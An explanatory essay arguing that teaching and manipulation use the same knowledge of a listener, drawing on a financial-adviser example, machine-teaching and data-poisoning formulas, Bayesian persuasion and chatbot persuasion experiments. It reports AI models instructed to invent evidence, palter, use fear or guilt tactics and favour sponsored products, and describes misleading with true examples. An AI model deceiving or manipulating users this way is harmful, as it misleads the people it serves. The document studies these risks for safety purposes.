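# Teaching, manipulation and models of people: why capability does not mark the line

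## The argument and the terms it uses

Teaching and manipulation are both ways of changing what another person believes or does, and both work better the more the teacher or manipulator knows about how the listener thinks. People admire teaching but condemn manipulation, and it is not obvious what the difference is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), philosophers seldom studied everyday manipulation in its own right until recently, and much of the present interest comes from worries about online platforms and other technology. Developers who want an AI system to teach without manipulating have to decide whether to restrict what it knows about people or to work on something else.

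A financial adviser notices that a client gives too much weight to recent losses. The client's savings are in a cheap, diversified fund that fell last year, and the client now talks about little else. The adviser could explain the error and show last year's fall beside the long-run figures, so that the client can see how little one bad year changes. Or the adviser could mention a recent crash, wait for the client to become afraid, and then offer a product that promises protection and charges 2% a year. (Over twenty years, a yearly charge of 2% on the whole balance takes about a third of what the client would otherwise have had.) The adviser knows the same thing about the client in both cases, and can sell the product without lying, because the crash really happened.

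Real advice can go the second way. Mullainathan, Nöth and Schoar (2010), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained auditors to advisers in the Boston area, posing as clients with roughly $50,000 or $100,000 of retirement savings. Some held 30% of their money in a single sector that had done well the year before, and asked which industries had been doing well lately. They made the opposite mistake to the client above, giving too much weight to recent gains. Others already held a cheap, well-diversified mix of index funds and bonds. In more than three quarters of the visits, the advisers asked about details such as income, occupation and family, so they did try to learn about the client. They then broadly supported the clients who were chasing returns, and urged those with the cheap portfolio to move into actively managed funds, which charge more. They suggested an actively managed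 fund in nearly half of the visits and an index fund in 7.5%. When they mentioned fees, they tended to play them down, for instance by saying that 2% was not much above the industry average.

Those percentages come from an early draft; Schoar (2025) puts the sample at over 450 visits. In the 2012 version, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar concluded that advisers left their clients' errors uncorrected and often strengthened those that earned the advisers money. The audit could not show what the advisers believed. Some may have thought active management was worth the money, and an adviser who shares the client's mistake is a poor teacher but not obviously a manipulator. The adviser in the example must therefore be one who knows the client is mistaken.

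AI systems now hold both kinds of conversation. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) starts from a test by Wu and colleagues in which the operator gently instructed twenty-three leading models to favour a sponsored flight. Most recommended it, although it cost about twice as much. In an honest use of persuasion, Ross, So and Lo (2026), in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, had a chatbot try to talk people out of the financial misconception they held most strongly. On a scale from −100 to 100, agreement with the misconception fell about 30 points further than agreement with a neutral statement, and the change was still there ten days later. In another of their studies, arguments pitched below a participant's financial knowledge moved people about 29 points less than arguments matched to it, while arguments pitched above it did no measurable harm. So an honest adviser also benefits from knowing roughly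 what the client already understands, if only to avoid talking down to them.

### The terms

*Influence* is any change one party causes in another's beliefs, feelings or choices. A *model of a person* is whatever a system has learned that lets it predict what a person believes, wants or will do in response to a message.

That second definition is deliberately broad. Psychologists often mean something narrower by "theory of mind". *Planning with Theory of Mind* (Ho, Saxe and Cushman, 2022) defines it as a causal model of how perceptions, beliefs and desires combine to produce actions, which excludes a set of observed regularities. The adviser might understand why last year's losses matter so much to this client, or might only have noticed that clients who talk this way tend to buy after hearing the word "crash". In either case, the adviser has a model of a person in the broad sense. The broad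 definition is also the safer one to apply to AI, since *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) reports that language models can persuade without using a causal model of the listener to plan what they say.

*Capability* is what a system can do if it tries, whatever its goal. An *objective* is what a system's training or instructions make it pursue. For the human adviser, capability corresponds to skill, and the objective corresponds to what the adviser wants, which may be the client's good or the commission.

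This report uses "objective" rather than "intention" because one can say what an algorithm's design favours without first deciding whether the algorithm can intend anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out versions of a website and keeps whichever ones increase some target behaviour, such as purchases. It could end up with tricks that anyone would call manipulation if a person had picked them. Philosophers disagree about whether this is manipulation proper, manipulation in a looser sense, or only something that resembles it.

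*Teaching* is influence meant to leave the learner with true beliefs or real skill, and able to check them. An adviser who says only "trust me, stay invested" may leave the client with a true belief, but the client can't check it and has learned nothing that would help them judge the next adviser.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses *persuasion* for any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. One kind it identifies is rational persuasion, which works through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the listener's scrutiny. The adviser with the long-run figures is persuading rationally as well as teaching.

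As a working description, *manipulation* is influence that is neither force nor honest persuasion and that people usually think is wrong. Philosophers dispute the exact definition, partly because much influence that is neither force nor argument seems harmless. For example, dressing up for a job interview gives an employer almost no rational evidence about what the applicant is like from day to day, but hardly anyone would call it manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of AI risks, notes that researchers also disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

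*Deception* is deliberately causing a false belief, which includes more than lying. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* defines a liar as someone who says something they believe is false, intending someone else to believe it. The adviser who brings up a real crash does not lie, but does deceive if the client is meant to leave with a false belief, such as that another crash is imminent. Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. Manipulation can also happen without deception, as when a teenager nags a parent for a new phone.

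### The five steps

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant urged their field to work more on ways to build advanced AI without using models of people. They were partly worried about manipulation, writing that "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space."

*Withholding* here means building or training an AI without a model of people, or without some part of one, as a safeguard. The argument against relying on it is as follows.

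1. Teaching and manipulation draw on the same knowledge of the listener.
2. Accounts of manipulation separate it from teaching by the means the influencer uses, by the aim the influencer pursues, or by the respect the influencer shows for the listener's reason.
3. So two influencers with equal knowledge of a listener can fall on opposite sides of the line.
4. So capability does not mark the line.
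5. So safety must rest on an AI's objectives, and not on withholding.

Step 1 is a claim about psychology, and it requires only that some knowledge about a person can be used either to teach or to manipulate them, as the adviser's knowledge of the client's fear can. It doesn't require every piece of knowledge to be equally useful for both. It also allows for the many manipulators who know almost nothing about their targets, such as someone who sends the same fraudulent email to a million people.

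Step 2 is a claim about theories. In the adviser's case, an account based on means faults the sale because the adviser played on fear where figures were available, one based on aims because of the commission, and one based on respect because the adviser used the client's fear to steer the client instead of giving the client something to think about. These accounts disagree about other cases, but all of them can condemn the sale regardless of how much the adviser knew. The literature on AI looks similar in this respect. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) surveys the possible notions of manipulation and finds that they depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Knowledge of the target is not one of the four. A reader can therefore accept step 2 without choosing between the accounts. The argument would fail if there were a convincing account on which knowledge by itself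 turned some piece of influence into manipulation.

Step 3 then requires only one pair of cases. If two cases match on one thing and differ on another, the first does not determine the second. The adviser's two possible meetings are such a pair.

There is a small gap between steps 3 and 4, because step 3 is about knowledge and step 4 is about capability, which also includes skill. An adviser might see the client's fear but lack the skill to exploit it, and someone could then argue that the honest and dishonest advisers differ in capability after all. The example closes this gap because the same person, with the same skills, could hold either meeting. Researchers who test AI systems have reason to make a similar distinction. Akbulut and colleagues measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how much it changes people's beliefs and behaviour, and they find that the frequency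 does not consistently predict the success.

Step 4 also allows that capability can increase harm. If two advisers both want the commission, the one who reads clients better will probably do more damage.

Step 5 is the most disputed, and it does not follow from the other four. They concern how to classify a piece of influence, whereas step 5 concerns where to put a safeguard, and a safeguard can work without acting on whatever marks the line. Oxygen does not distinguish a fire in the grate from a house on fire, but without oxygen both go out. In the same way, an adviser who knew nothing about the client's fear could not aim a sales pitch at it. (Nor could that adviser correct the error behind it.)

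An employer that wants to protect an adviser's clients could change the adviser's incentives by paying a flat salary instead of commission. It could withhold the client's file from the adviser. Or it could set rules for the meeting, such as requiring the adviser to state the total cost before any sale, regardless of what the adviser knows or wants. AI developers can likewise act on a system's objectives, its knowledge or its conduct. It does not follow from steps 1 to 4 that they should act on objectives, let alone that they should leave knowledge and conduct alone.

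The argument needs further premises to reach step 5. One is that withholding knowledge of people from a system is impractical or would lose too much teaching. That loss surely varies with the job. A tutor with no idea what pupils find confusing is a bad tutor, while a system that proves theorems might need very little knowledge of people. The argument also needs some reason to think that rules of conduct are not enough by themselves, perhaps because a system with a bad objective and a good model of its listener would find ways to mislead that nobody had thought to forbid.

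The argument depends most on the premise that developers can give a system the objective they intend and can tell whether they have succeeded. If they often fail, the facts behind step 4 start to favour withholding knowledge of people from the system. That knowledge would not keep a system with the wrong objective from manipulating people, and ignorance might at least limit what it could do to them.

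## How one model of a listener serves both teaching and misleading

Step 1 of the argument is that teaching and manipulation use the same knowledge of the listener. Plato and Aristotle had versions of this idea, and researchers in computer science and economics have since expressed it in equations. The equations show that a teacher and a misleader do not always need the same amount of knowledge.

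### Powers for opposites

In *Metaphysics*, Aristotle distinguished powers that have one effect from powers that have two opposite effects. A hot thing can only heat, but a doctor's skill can produce health or disease, because anyone who understands health also understands how to remove it. He added that the skill does not relate to both results "in the same way", because medicine is knowledge of health in its own right and of disease only as the absence of health. He later argued that since a power over two opposites cannot produce both at once, something else has to decide between them, which he called "desire or will".

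Plato's *Hippias* contains a stranger version, in which Socrates argues that the honest person and the liar are the same person. Someone who is bad at arithmetic and tries to lie about three times seven hundred might give the right answer by accident, whereas a good calculator can give a wrong answer every time. Aristotle objected that this counts people as false merely because they are able to deceive. For him a false person is someone who is ready with falsehoods and fond of them for their own sake. (He also mentioned being good at getting others to believe them, so ability does not drop out of his account altogether.)

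In another of Plato's dialogues, the orator Gorgias uses the idea to defend people who teach rhetoric. He says that if a trained boxer hits his father, nobody should banish the boxing teacher, and if a pupil uses rhetoric unjustly, people should likewise blame the pupil. Barney, in *Gorgias’ Defense* (2010), argues that this defense fails as Plato presents it. Boxers very rarely attack their parents, which is probably why nobody blames their teachers, but people misused rhetoric often enough that Gorgias felt he had to answer for it. He doesn't mention doing anything to make pupils use the skill justly, and he has just advertised it as a way to make slaves of doctors and trainers. Barney compares teaching rhetoric to a case in the *Republic* in which someone has borrowed weapons from a friend who has since gone mad. Returning the weapons would make the friend much more able to hurt people,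 even though it would not give him any new wish to do so.

So even if Gorgias is right that the skill is not wicked, he could be wrong to teach it to everyone who pays. The argument about AI has a similar gap between steps 4 and 5.

According to Barney, Aristotle and the rhetoric teacher Isocrates both adopted a simpler form of the defence. Aristotle replied to critics that people can also do great harm with strength, health, wealth and every other good thing except virtue. He held that purpose, not ability, makes someone a sophist, by which he meant a person who chooses to argue deceptively. He noticed that people had no matching word for a dishonest orator and called honest and dishonest speakers alike "rhetoricians". Barney thinks both men misread Plato, who objected to what rhetoric is, not just to the harm it can do.

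These examples mostly concern knowledge of a subject. The calculator can do arithmetic without any information about the person using it. The argument about AI depends on the claim holding for knowledge of the listener, and *machine teaching* gives a more exact way to test that.

### Choosing examples for a learner

A machine-learning program starts with data and works out an answer. In machine teaching the teacher already has the answer and looks for data that will lead a learner to it. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, give the example of a geologist who can sort rocks into types but cannot put that ability directly into students' heads, and so has to pick samples from which they will work it out. One simple form of the teacher's problem is

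$$\min_{D,\,\hat\theta}\ \|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2+\eta\,\|D\|_0\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \hat\theta=A(D).$$

Here $D$ is the set of examples, $\|D\|_0$ is their number, and $A$ is the rule the learner uses to turn examples into a conclusion $\hat\theta$. The target $\theta^*$ is the conclusion the teacher wants the learner to reach. The teacher picks examples that bring the learner's conclusion close to the target, and $\eta$ sets how much the teacher cares about keeping the lesson short.

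The rule $A$ is the teacher's model of the listener, and the teacher needs it to write down the problem. A teacher who does not know $A$ at first can sometimes learn enough by trying examples and watching what happens. The formula does not require $\theta^*$ to be true.

*Data poisoning* is an attack in which someone alters the data that a program learns from. For instance, a spam filter may keep adjusting itself to the email it receives, and a spammer who knows how it does so can send messages designed to shift it until some spam gets through. Zhu and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

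$$\min_{\delta,\,\hat\theta}\ \|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|+\eta\,\|\delta\|\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \hat\theta=A(D+\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the data and $\theta^*$ is now whatever the attacker wants the program to learn. They call this "a special case of machine teaching". They also list the ways in which teaching problems can vary, and they put how much the teacher knows about the student and whether the teacher is friend or foe under separate headings. The attacker's problem does differ from the geologist's in one respect besides the target. The cost is now the size of the alteration, because the attacker wants to avoid detection and the geologist has nothing to hide.

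A teacher who chooses the examples can teach with fewer of them. Suppose a client wants to know how high a fund's yearly fee can go before a cheaper fund becomes the better buy. The client knows the answer is between 0% and 1%, and it is in fact 0.30%. The client learns from examples of funds with various fees, each labelled "good value" or "poor value". Zhu and colleagues analyse the same problem for a number between 0 and 1. To get within 0.001 of the right number, a learner needs on the order of a thousand random examples. A learner who can choose which cases to ask about needs about ten, because each question can halve the remaining range. A teacher who knows the answer needs only two examples for any level of precision, one on each side of the answer and as close together as necessary.

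An honest adviser could therefore show the client a good-value fund at 0.29% and a poor-value fund at 0.31%. A client who guesses that the cutoff is halfway between them learns the right answer, 0.30%.

Now suppose the adviser wants to sell a fund that charges 0.50%. The adviser can show the client the same 0.29% fund alongside one that charges 0.91%. Both labels are still true, but the midpoint is now 0.60%, so the client concludes that the 0.50% fund is good value.

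True labels limit how far the adviser can shift the midpoint. The highest possible midpoint is about 0.65%, from a good fund just under 0.30% and a poor one at 1%. The lowest is 0.15%, from a free fund and a poor one at 0.30%. To sell a fund at 0.80% in this way, the adviser would have to use a false label.

Clients may also guess differently. The table gives what three kinds of client would conclude from each pair of examples.

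| The client guesses | Good at 0.29%, poor at 0.31% (both true) | Good at 0.29%, poor at 0.91% (both true) | Good at 0.59% (false), poor at 0.61% (true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the bottom of the gap | 0.29% | 0.29% | 0.59% |
| the midpoint | 0.30% | 0.60% | 0.60% |
| the top of the gap | 0.31% | 0.91% | 0.61% |

The honest pair works on any *consistent* learner, meaning one whose conclusion fits all the examples, because every such conclusion falls between 0.29% and 0.31%. Whether the misleading pair of true examples works depends on the learner's guessing rule. A cautious client who assumes the lowest possible answer stays at 0.29% and does not buy. The adviser needs to know that this client is not cautious, but does not need to know the exact rule, since any guess above 0.50% makes the sale.

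An adviser who is willing to lie doesn't need this knowledge of the listener. A single false label on the fund at 0.59% moves every consistent client to about 0.60%. In this example, *paltering* (misleading someone with statements that are each true) requires the most knowledge of the listener.

This counts slightly in favour of withholding the client's guessing habit from the adviser. The honest lesson would work as well as before and lying would be as easy, but paltering (misleading with true statements) would no longer work reliably. But this result depends on the learner being consistent, and not all learners are.

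### A listener who discounts what it hears

*Ridge regression* is a common statistical method that pulls estimates towards zero, which helps to keep them from following noise in the data. Suppose a learner is trying to find the number $\theta$ in the rule $y=\theta x$, and has a single example $(x, y)$. An ordinary learner would pick the $\theta$ that fits the example exactly. A ridge learner also pays a penalty for large values of $\theta$, and minimises

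$$(\theta x-y)^2+\lambda\theta^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \hat\theta=\frac{xy}{x^2+\lambda}.$$

Suppose the true value of $\theta$ is 2, $x=1$ and $\lambda=1$. The true example is then $y=2$, and the learner concludes that $\theta$ is $2/(1+1)=1$. The teacher has to give $y=4$ for the learner to conclude that $\theta$ is 2. As Zhu and colleagues put it, the teacher must "nudge" the example off the true line, by an amount that depends on $\lambda$.

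In the adviser example, this listener is a client who believes half of any figure about fees. Suppose the fund charges 2% a year. An adviser who wants the client to know this, and can state only one figure, has to say 4%, which is false. An adviser who wants the client to underestimate the fee only has to state the true figure, because the client will then believe it is 1%. Both advisers need to know that the client halves what they hear, so the teacher has no advantage in this case.

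Zhu and colleagues distinguish an honest teacher, who may use only correct labels, from a lying teacher, who may use any, and note that lying may raise ethical questions in education. An honest teacher can still give more evidence here. After $n$ true examples at $x=1$, the ridge learner's estimate is $2n/(n+1)$, so nine examples bring it to 1.8 and ninety-nine bring it to 1.98. A single true example at $x=10$ also gives 1.98. A teacher with enough time or better examples therefore does not need the false figure as a shortcut.

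This shortcut also works for only one listener. A client who takes figures at face value will believe 4% if told 4%. Zhu and colleagues note that a teacher who must give the same examples to learners with different rules generally can't teach all of them perfectly, even with full knowledge of each. Plenty of true evidence would bring both of these clients close to 2%. So an honest teacher can often make up for not knowing the listener by giving more or better evidence, though this takes more time. This matters for judging how much worse an AI tutor would teach if its developers withheld such knowledge.

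People sometimes discount what they hear. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) asked participants questions such as which period a painting came from. They then showed participants an AI's answer and its confidence, and let them revise their own answers. The "AI" answer was actually the average answer of earlier participants. It was right about 80% of the time, and its stated confidence roughly matched how often it was right. Even so, participants left their answers unchanged about half the time.

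The researchers then trained a model to predict when people would change an answer and by how much, based on their first answers, the advice, and details such as age and sex. They used this model to search for the way of displaying the AI's confidence that would make people's final answers most accurate. The display could not change which answer the AI recommended, and it generally showed more confidence than the AI had. This display improved people's final answers in four tasks with hundreds of participants. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that the AI can mislead the user in their experiments, and say their methods are not suitable for practical use.

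Researchers used a model of people to find a false statement about confidence that would make people more accurate. Someone who wanted participants to accept a sponsor's answer could run the same search with a different goal.

Overstatement may also stop working after a while. The participants got no feedback on individual questions, so they had little chance to learn how far to trust the advice. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people who dealt with an AI repeatedly changed both their general trust in it and how strongly they reacted to its confidence. An exaggeration that at first corrected for people's caution could later leave them overconfident, and the teacher would then need a new model of them.

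### Listeners who know that someone chose the evidence

The client who guesses midpoints takes the examples as they come and does not ask why the adviser picked them. Real students often assume that a teacher picks examples in order to help. Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017), in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, describe a model of this by Shafto and co-workers, often called Bayesian teaching. It has two equations:

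$$P_{\text{teacher}}(e\mid c)\ \propto\ \big(P_{\text{student}}(c\mid e)\big)^{\alpha}$$

$$P_{\text{student}}(c\mid e)\ \propto\ P_{\text{teacher}}(e\mid c)\,P(c)$$

The teacher tends to choose the example $e$ that makes the student most likely to infer the concept $c$, and $\alpha$ sets how strong that tendency is. The student starts with a prior belief $P(c)$ and updates it, taking into account that a helpful teacher chose the example. Each equation contains the other, so the teacher's model of the student includes the student's model of the teacher.

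In a standard test, the teacher knows where a rectangle is and shows the student points inside it. Human teachers tend to show two opposite corners. A student who thought the points were random would still find many larger rectangles plausible, but a student who expects help can take the points as corners and identify the rectangle at once.

A misleader can exploit the same expectation. Suppose the true rectangle runs from 0 to 10 in both directions, and someone shows the points (4, 4) and (6, 6). Both are inside, so neither example is false, but a student who trusts them to mark opposite corners will infer a square of side 2. A suspicious student would be harder to fool but would also learn more slowly from a good teacher.

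Milli and colleagues got a neural network to teach in a similar way. They trained a "student" network on random points, then a "teacher" network to pick points that would make the student's guess as accurate as possible. The teacher learned to give points close to opposite corners. Nothing in its training required the points to lie inside the rectangle. It gave truthful examples because its objective was to make the student's guess accurate, and the student had learned to expect points inside. If the researchers had scored the student's guess against some other rectangle, the same training would presumably have produced a teacher that misled the student.

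A listener can also know that the speaker is not trying to help. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) consider a prosecutor who wants convictions, whatever the truth, and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor decides what the investigation will look for, such as by choosing which tests to order, and must report the full result. The judge knows all this.

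The judge acquits everyone if there is no evidence, and convicts 30% of defendants if the investigation always reveals the truth. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always gives an incriminating result for a guilty defendant and gives one with probability 3/7 for an innocent defendant. Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones then get the incriminating result. Each of these 60 is guilty with probability one half, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. The other 40 are certainly innocent, so the judge acquits them.

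The judge decides 70 of the 100 cases correctly, convicting the 30 guilty defendants and acquitting 40 innocent ones. Acquitting everyone without any evidence would also have been right 70 times. The investigation therefore leads to twice as many convictions as revealing the full truth would, without making the judge any more accurate.

The judge correctly believes that each convicted defendant is guilty with probability one half, so "misleading" isn't quite the right word for what the prosecutor has done. The judge's beliefs also average out to the starting 30%, as Bayes's rule requires, since $0.6\times0.5+0.4\times0=0.3$. The prosecutor has told no lies and hidden no results, but has used knowledge of the judge's starting belief and of how probable guilt must be for the judge to convict.

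An adviser with the same knowledge who shared the judge's goal would disclose everything. If the judge thinks guilt has probability $\mu$, the chance of a correct verdict is the larger of $\mu$ and $1-\mu$. This chance is lowest when $\mu$ is one half and highest when $\mu$ is 0 or 1, so the adviser gains by moving the judge's belief as close to certainty as the evidence allows, and all 100 verdicts are correct. The prosecutor gains nothing from raising the probability of guilt above one half, so designs an investigation that stops there.

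The two parties do not have to share every goal for this to happen. Kamenica and Gentzkow also describe a lobbyist who commissions a study to influence a politician. The politician wants the policy that is best for society. The lobbyist's favourite policy is a weighted average of the socially best policy and one outside the range the politician can choose from. The lobbyist does best to reveal everything if the weight on the socially best policy is above one half, and nothing if it is below. How extreme the outside policy is does not affect what the study should disclose. In general, though, making the two parties' goals more similar can reduce how much information the speaker shares, because the speaker may then need less of it to get the desired result.

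The law forces the prosecutor to report every result, but *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) shows that, under fairly general conditions, a speaker who can hide results does as well as one who must report them all. This speaker runs tests in private and chooses which results to show, but cannot fake a result. The listener knows that the speaker may be hiding some results and so treats a favourable one with suspicion. In the paper's main example, the speaker uses a more demanding test, whose favourable result is strong enough evidence to make up for that suspicion.

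### Lessons that change how the listener reasons

In all these models, the listener's way of reasoning stays the same. The ridge learner keeps shrinking estimates and the judge keeps applying Bayes's rule, so the teacher can only change what they conclude. But a client who halves every figure would be helped most by an explanation of the habit and how to correct it. The client would then believe 2% when this adviser, or any other, said 2%.

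The teacher could also try to change the learner's habit, but would then need a further model of how the learner's habits respond to lessons, and that model would itself stay fixed. Zhu and colleagues do allow for students who know something about their teacher. In one case they describe, the teacher has assumed the wrong amount of shrinking, and a student who knows what the teacher assumed can work out what the teaching example should have been. But the student must already know what the teacher assumed and does not learn it from the lesson.

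The models also leave out manipulation that works by making people reason worse. The adviser in the earlier example waited until the client was afraid before offering the product, but the prosecutor has no way to frighten the judge.

Step 1 still holds despite these omissions, because an adviser has to recognise a client's habit of halving figures either to explain it or to exploit it. Once the client drops the habit, an adviser can no longer mislead the client about a fee by stating it accurately. An honest adviser therefore has good reason to explain the habit, even though doing so makes what the adviser knows about the client out of date. An adviser who exploits the habit needs the client never to find out about it.

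## Experiments that keep the ability fixed and change the instruction

The equations in the previous section describe invented listeners, but researchers have also tested the idea on real people. They gave the same chatbot opposite instructions and measured how far it changed people's minds. The chatbot has the same knowledge of people under both instructions, so any difference in its effect on them must come from the instruction.

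### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments of this kind with 3,996 American adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who rated it between 25 and 75, so that a chatbot could move them either way. They told the chatbot to argue either that the theory was true or that it was false. The two sets of instructions differed only in which side to argue, and in three of the experiments both allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories as false.

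One experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, in conversations that typically lasted about five minutes. Belief in a theory rose by 13.6 points on average when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

The chatbot that argued against the theory also had permission to lie, so it was not quite like the honest adviser in the earlier example. Of its checkable claims, 11.8% were false, compared with 26.5% when it argued for the theory. It left people closer to the truth, but someone who defines manipulation by the means used could say that it manipulated them too. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the same abilities can move beliefs towards or away from the truth, but weaker evidence about teaching.

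Large shifts in belief also favoured the truth, which the averages don't show. Belief moved by 40 points or more in 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory, but in 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguing for the theory more often produced small shifts, as if it persuaded many people that the theory might have some truth to it but few that it was right.

Corrections also worked well. After the chatbot had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it had probably misled them, and a second chatbot went through its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. But the correction came immediately, and the second chatbot could see the whole earlier conversation. People misled by a chatbot at home are unlikely to get a correction like that.

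In another of the experiments, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Hearing the case against a theory cut the share of people who said they would probably post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points, while hearing the case for it raised the share by less than 9 points, even with models that had changed private belief just as much.

Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments and found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. Age, religion and political views made no reliable difference. Being able to tell who trusted it would therefore help a chatbot persuade people whichever side it argued, as step 1 predicts.

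### Telling the chatbot to be accurate

The researchers also told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, instead of letting it invent evidence. Arguing for the theory then raised belief by just 4.55 points, while arguing against it still lowered belief by about 11. The table compares these results with those for other models, all of which were allowed to invent evidence.

| Model | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory | Change when told to argue against it |
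|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

(The last three models talked to a younger group of people and wrote about twice as much, so their larger figures do not necessarily mean that they argue better.)

The accuracy instruction worked partly by changing which side GPT-4o took. When told to promote a theory, GPT-4o did not try to in 14.8% of conversations, and often argued against the theory while setting out accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, it argued for the theory but had only 64% of the effect it had without the accuracy instruction.

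It still had some effect because it could palter, by picking out suggestive facts, leaving out context, or putting true claims side by side so that they implied something false. Even with permission to lie, GPT-4o raised belief by about 11 points in the most accurate quarter of the conversations in which it promoted a theory, not far below its overall average. In the previous section's fund example, the adviser could mislead the client with true labels, but only to a limited extent, and something similar seems to have happened here.

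OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the same permission to invent evidence as the other models, but when the researchers told it to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of cases and refused in another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Only 3.6% of GPT-5.2's claims were false, compared with between 41% and 89% for Claude, Gemini and Grok. Inability probably doesn't explain the difference, since GPT-5.2 changed people's minds by a similar amount in the direction opposite to its instructions.

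Its refusals also show a limit of this kind of experiment. Training can give a model objectives that override an instruction. So a model that follows instructions in an experiment might pursue something else when it has none, and training on users' feedback can produce manipulation that nobody asked for. The experiments show that changing the instruction can put the same abilities to a different use, but not that developers can reliably train a good objective into a model, which step 5 needs.

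### Asking for manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues changed how the chatbot argued, rather than which conclusion it argued for, as Costello and colleagues had done. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, who discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with it. In the investment task, people divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a steady fund and a risky one, and the chatbot had a hidden goal of moving more of the money into one of the funds.

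Some participants talked to a chatbot instructed to use particular manipulative tactics. Others talked to one that had a hidden goal but no instructions to use those tactics, and was told not to deceive anyone or make things up. A comparison group read a set of cards that favoured one side.

The researchers looked for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. They counted these tactics only in conversations about public policy, the only subject on which they had checked their automated judge. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to use them, and in 8.8% of replies from the chatbot given only a hidden goal. An instruction not to deceive does not rule out all eight tactics, because an appeal to guilt need not contain anything false.

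Using the tactics more than three times as often usually made little difference to the results. On public policy, both chatbots did better than the cards on most measures and did not differ significantly from each other. In a few places the manipulative instructions had more effect, leading more people to strengthen the preference they already had in the investment task and more people to switch supplements in the health task.

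Appeals to fear or guilt may have backfired, since conversations that included them tended to produce less change. Conversations in which the chatbot attacked another group of people, or made participants doubt what was going on around them, tended to produce more. These are correlations, and the chatbot may have used fear when a participant was already resisting. People in India also responded differently from people in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

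Both chatbots hid their goal, so neither was teaching. But a developer who measured only how many people changed their minds would have missed most of the difference between them. That difference matters a great deal to anyone who distinguishes teaching from manipulation by the means used.

### Changing what the chatbot knows about the person

Other experiments keep the goal fixed and change what information the chatbot has about its listener. These experiments are relevant to withholding because there is little point in keeping facts about users from a chatbot if it persuades just as well without them.

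In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Some of the models had information about the person they were talking to, such as their age, party, opinion on the issue and reasons for holding it. This *personalisation*, or fitting a message to facts about one listener, added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect on average, and no method of personalising added more than 1 point. An average conversation moved people by about 9 points.

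The wording of the instructions made more difference. Models told to give plenty of facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told simply to be as persuasive as they could. *Post-training*, the further training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of text, increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%.

These gains tended to come with lower accuracy. When one version of GPT-4o was told to give plenty of facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. That seems to conflict with the experiments on conspiracy theories, in which an instruction to be accurate made models much less effective at promoting the theories. One possible reason is that some true facts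 usually support each side of a political issue, whereas few support a false conspiracy theory.

Models of people can matter even though personalisation had a small effect, because one of the post-training methods relied on a model of how people in general respond. The researchers trained this model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a participant's belief. At every turn, a chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one predicted to change belief the most. This raised the effect of a small chatbot model from about 6 points to about 9, making it as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o.

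On the openly available models, the method also reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, although nobody had told the models to be less accurate. Of everything in these experiments, the method is closest to a trained objective, because it selects replies by how much they change belief, regardless of whether they are true.

A developer could delete every fact about the individual user, and the model would still have its most useful knowledge of people. Models without personalisation could also read whatever the participant typed. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from it. That could be because the model adapted to what the person said, or because it had room to say more.

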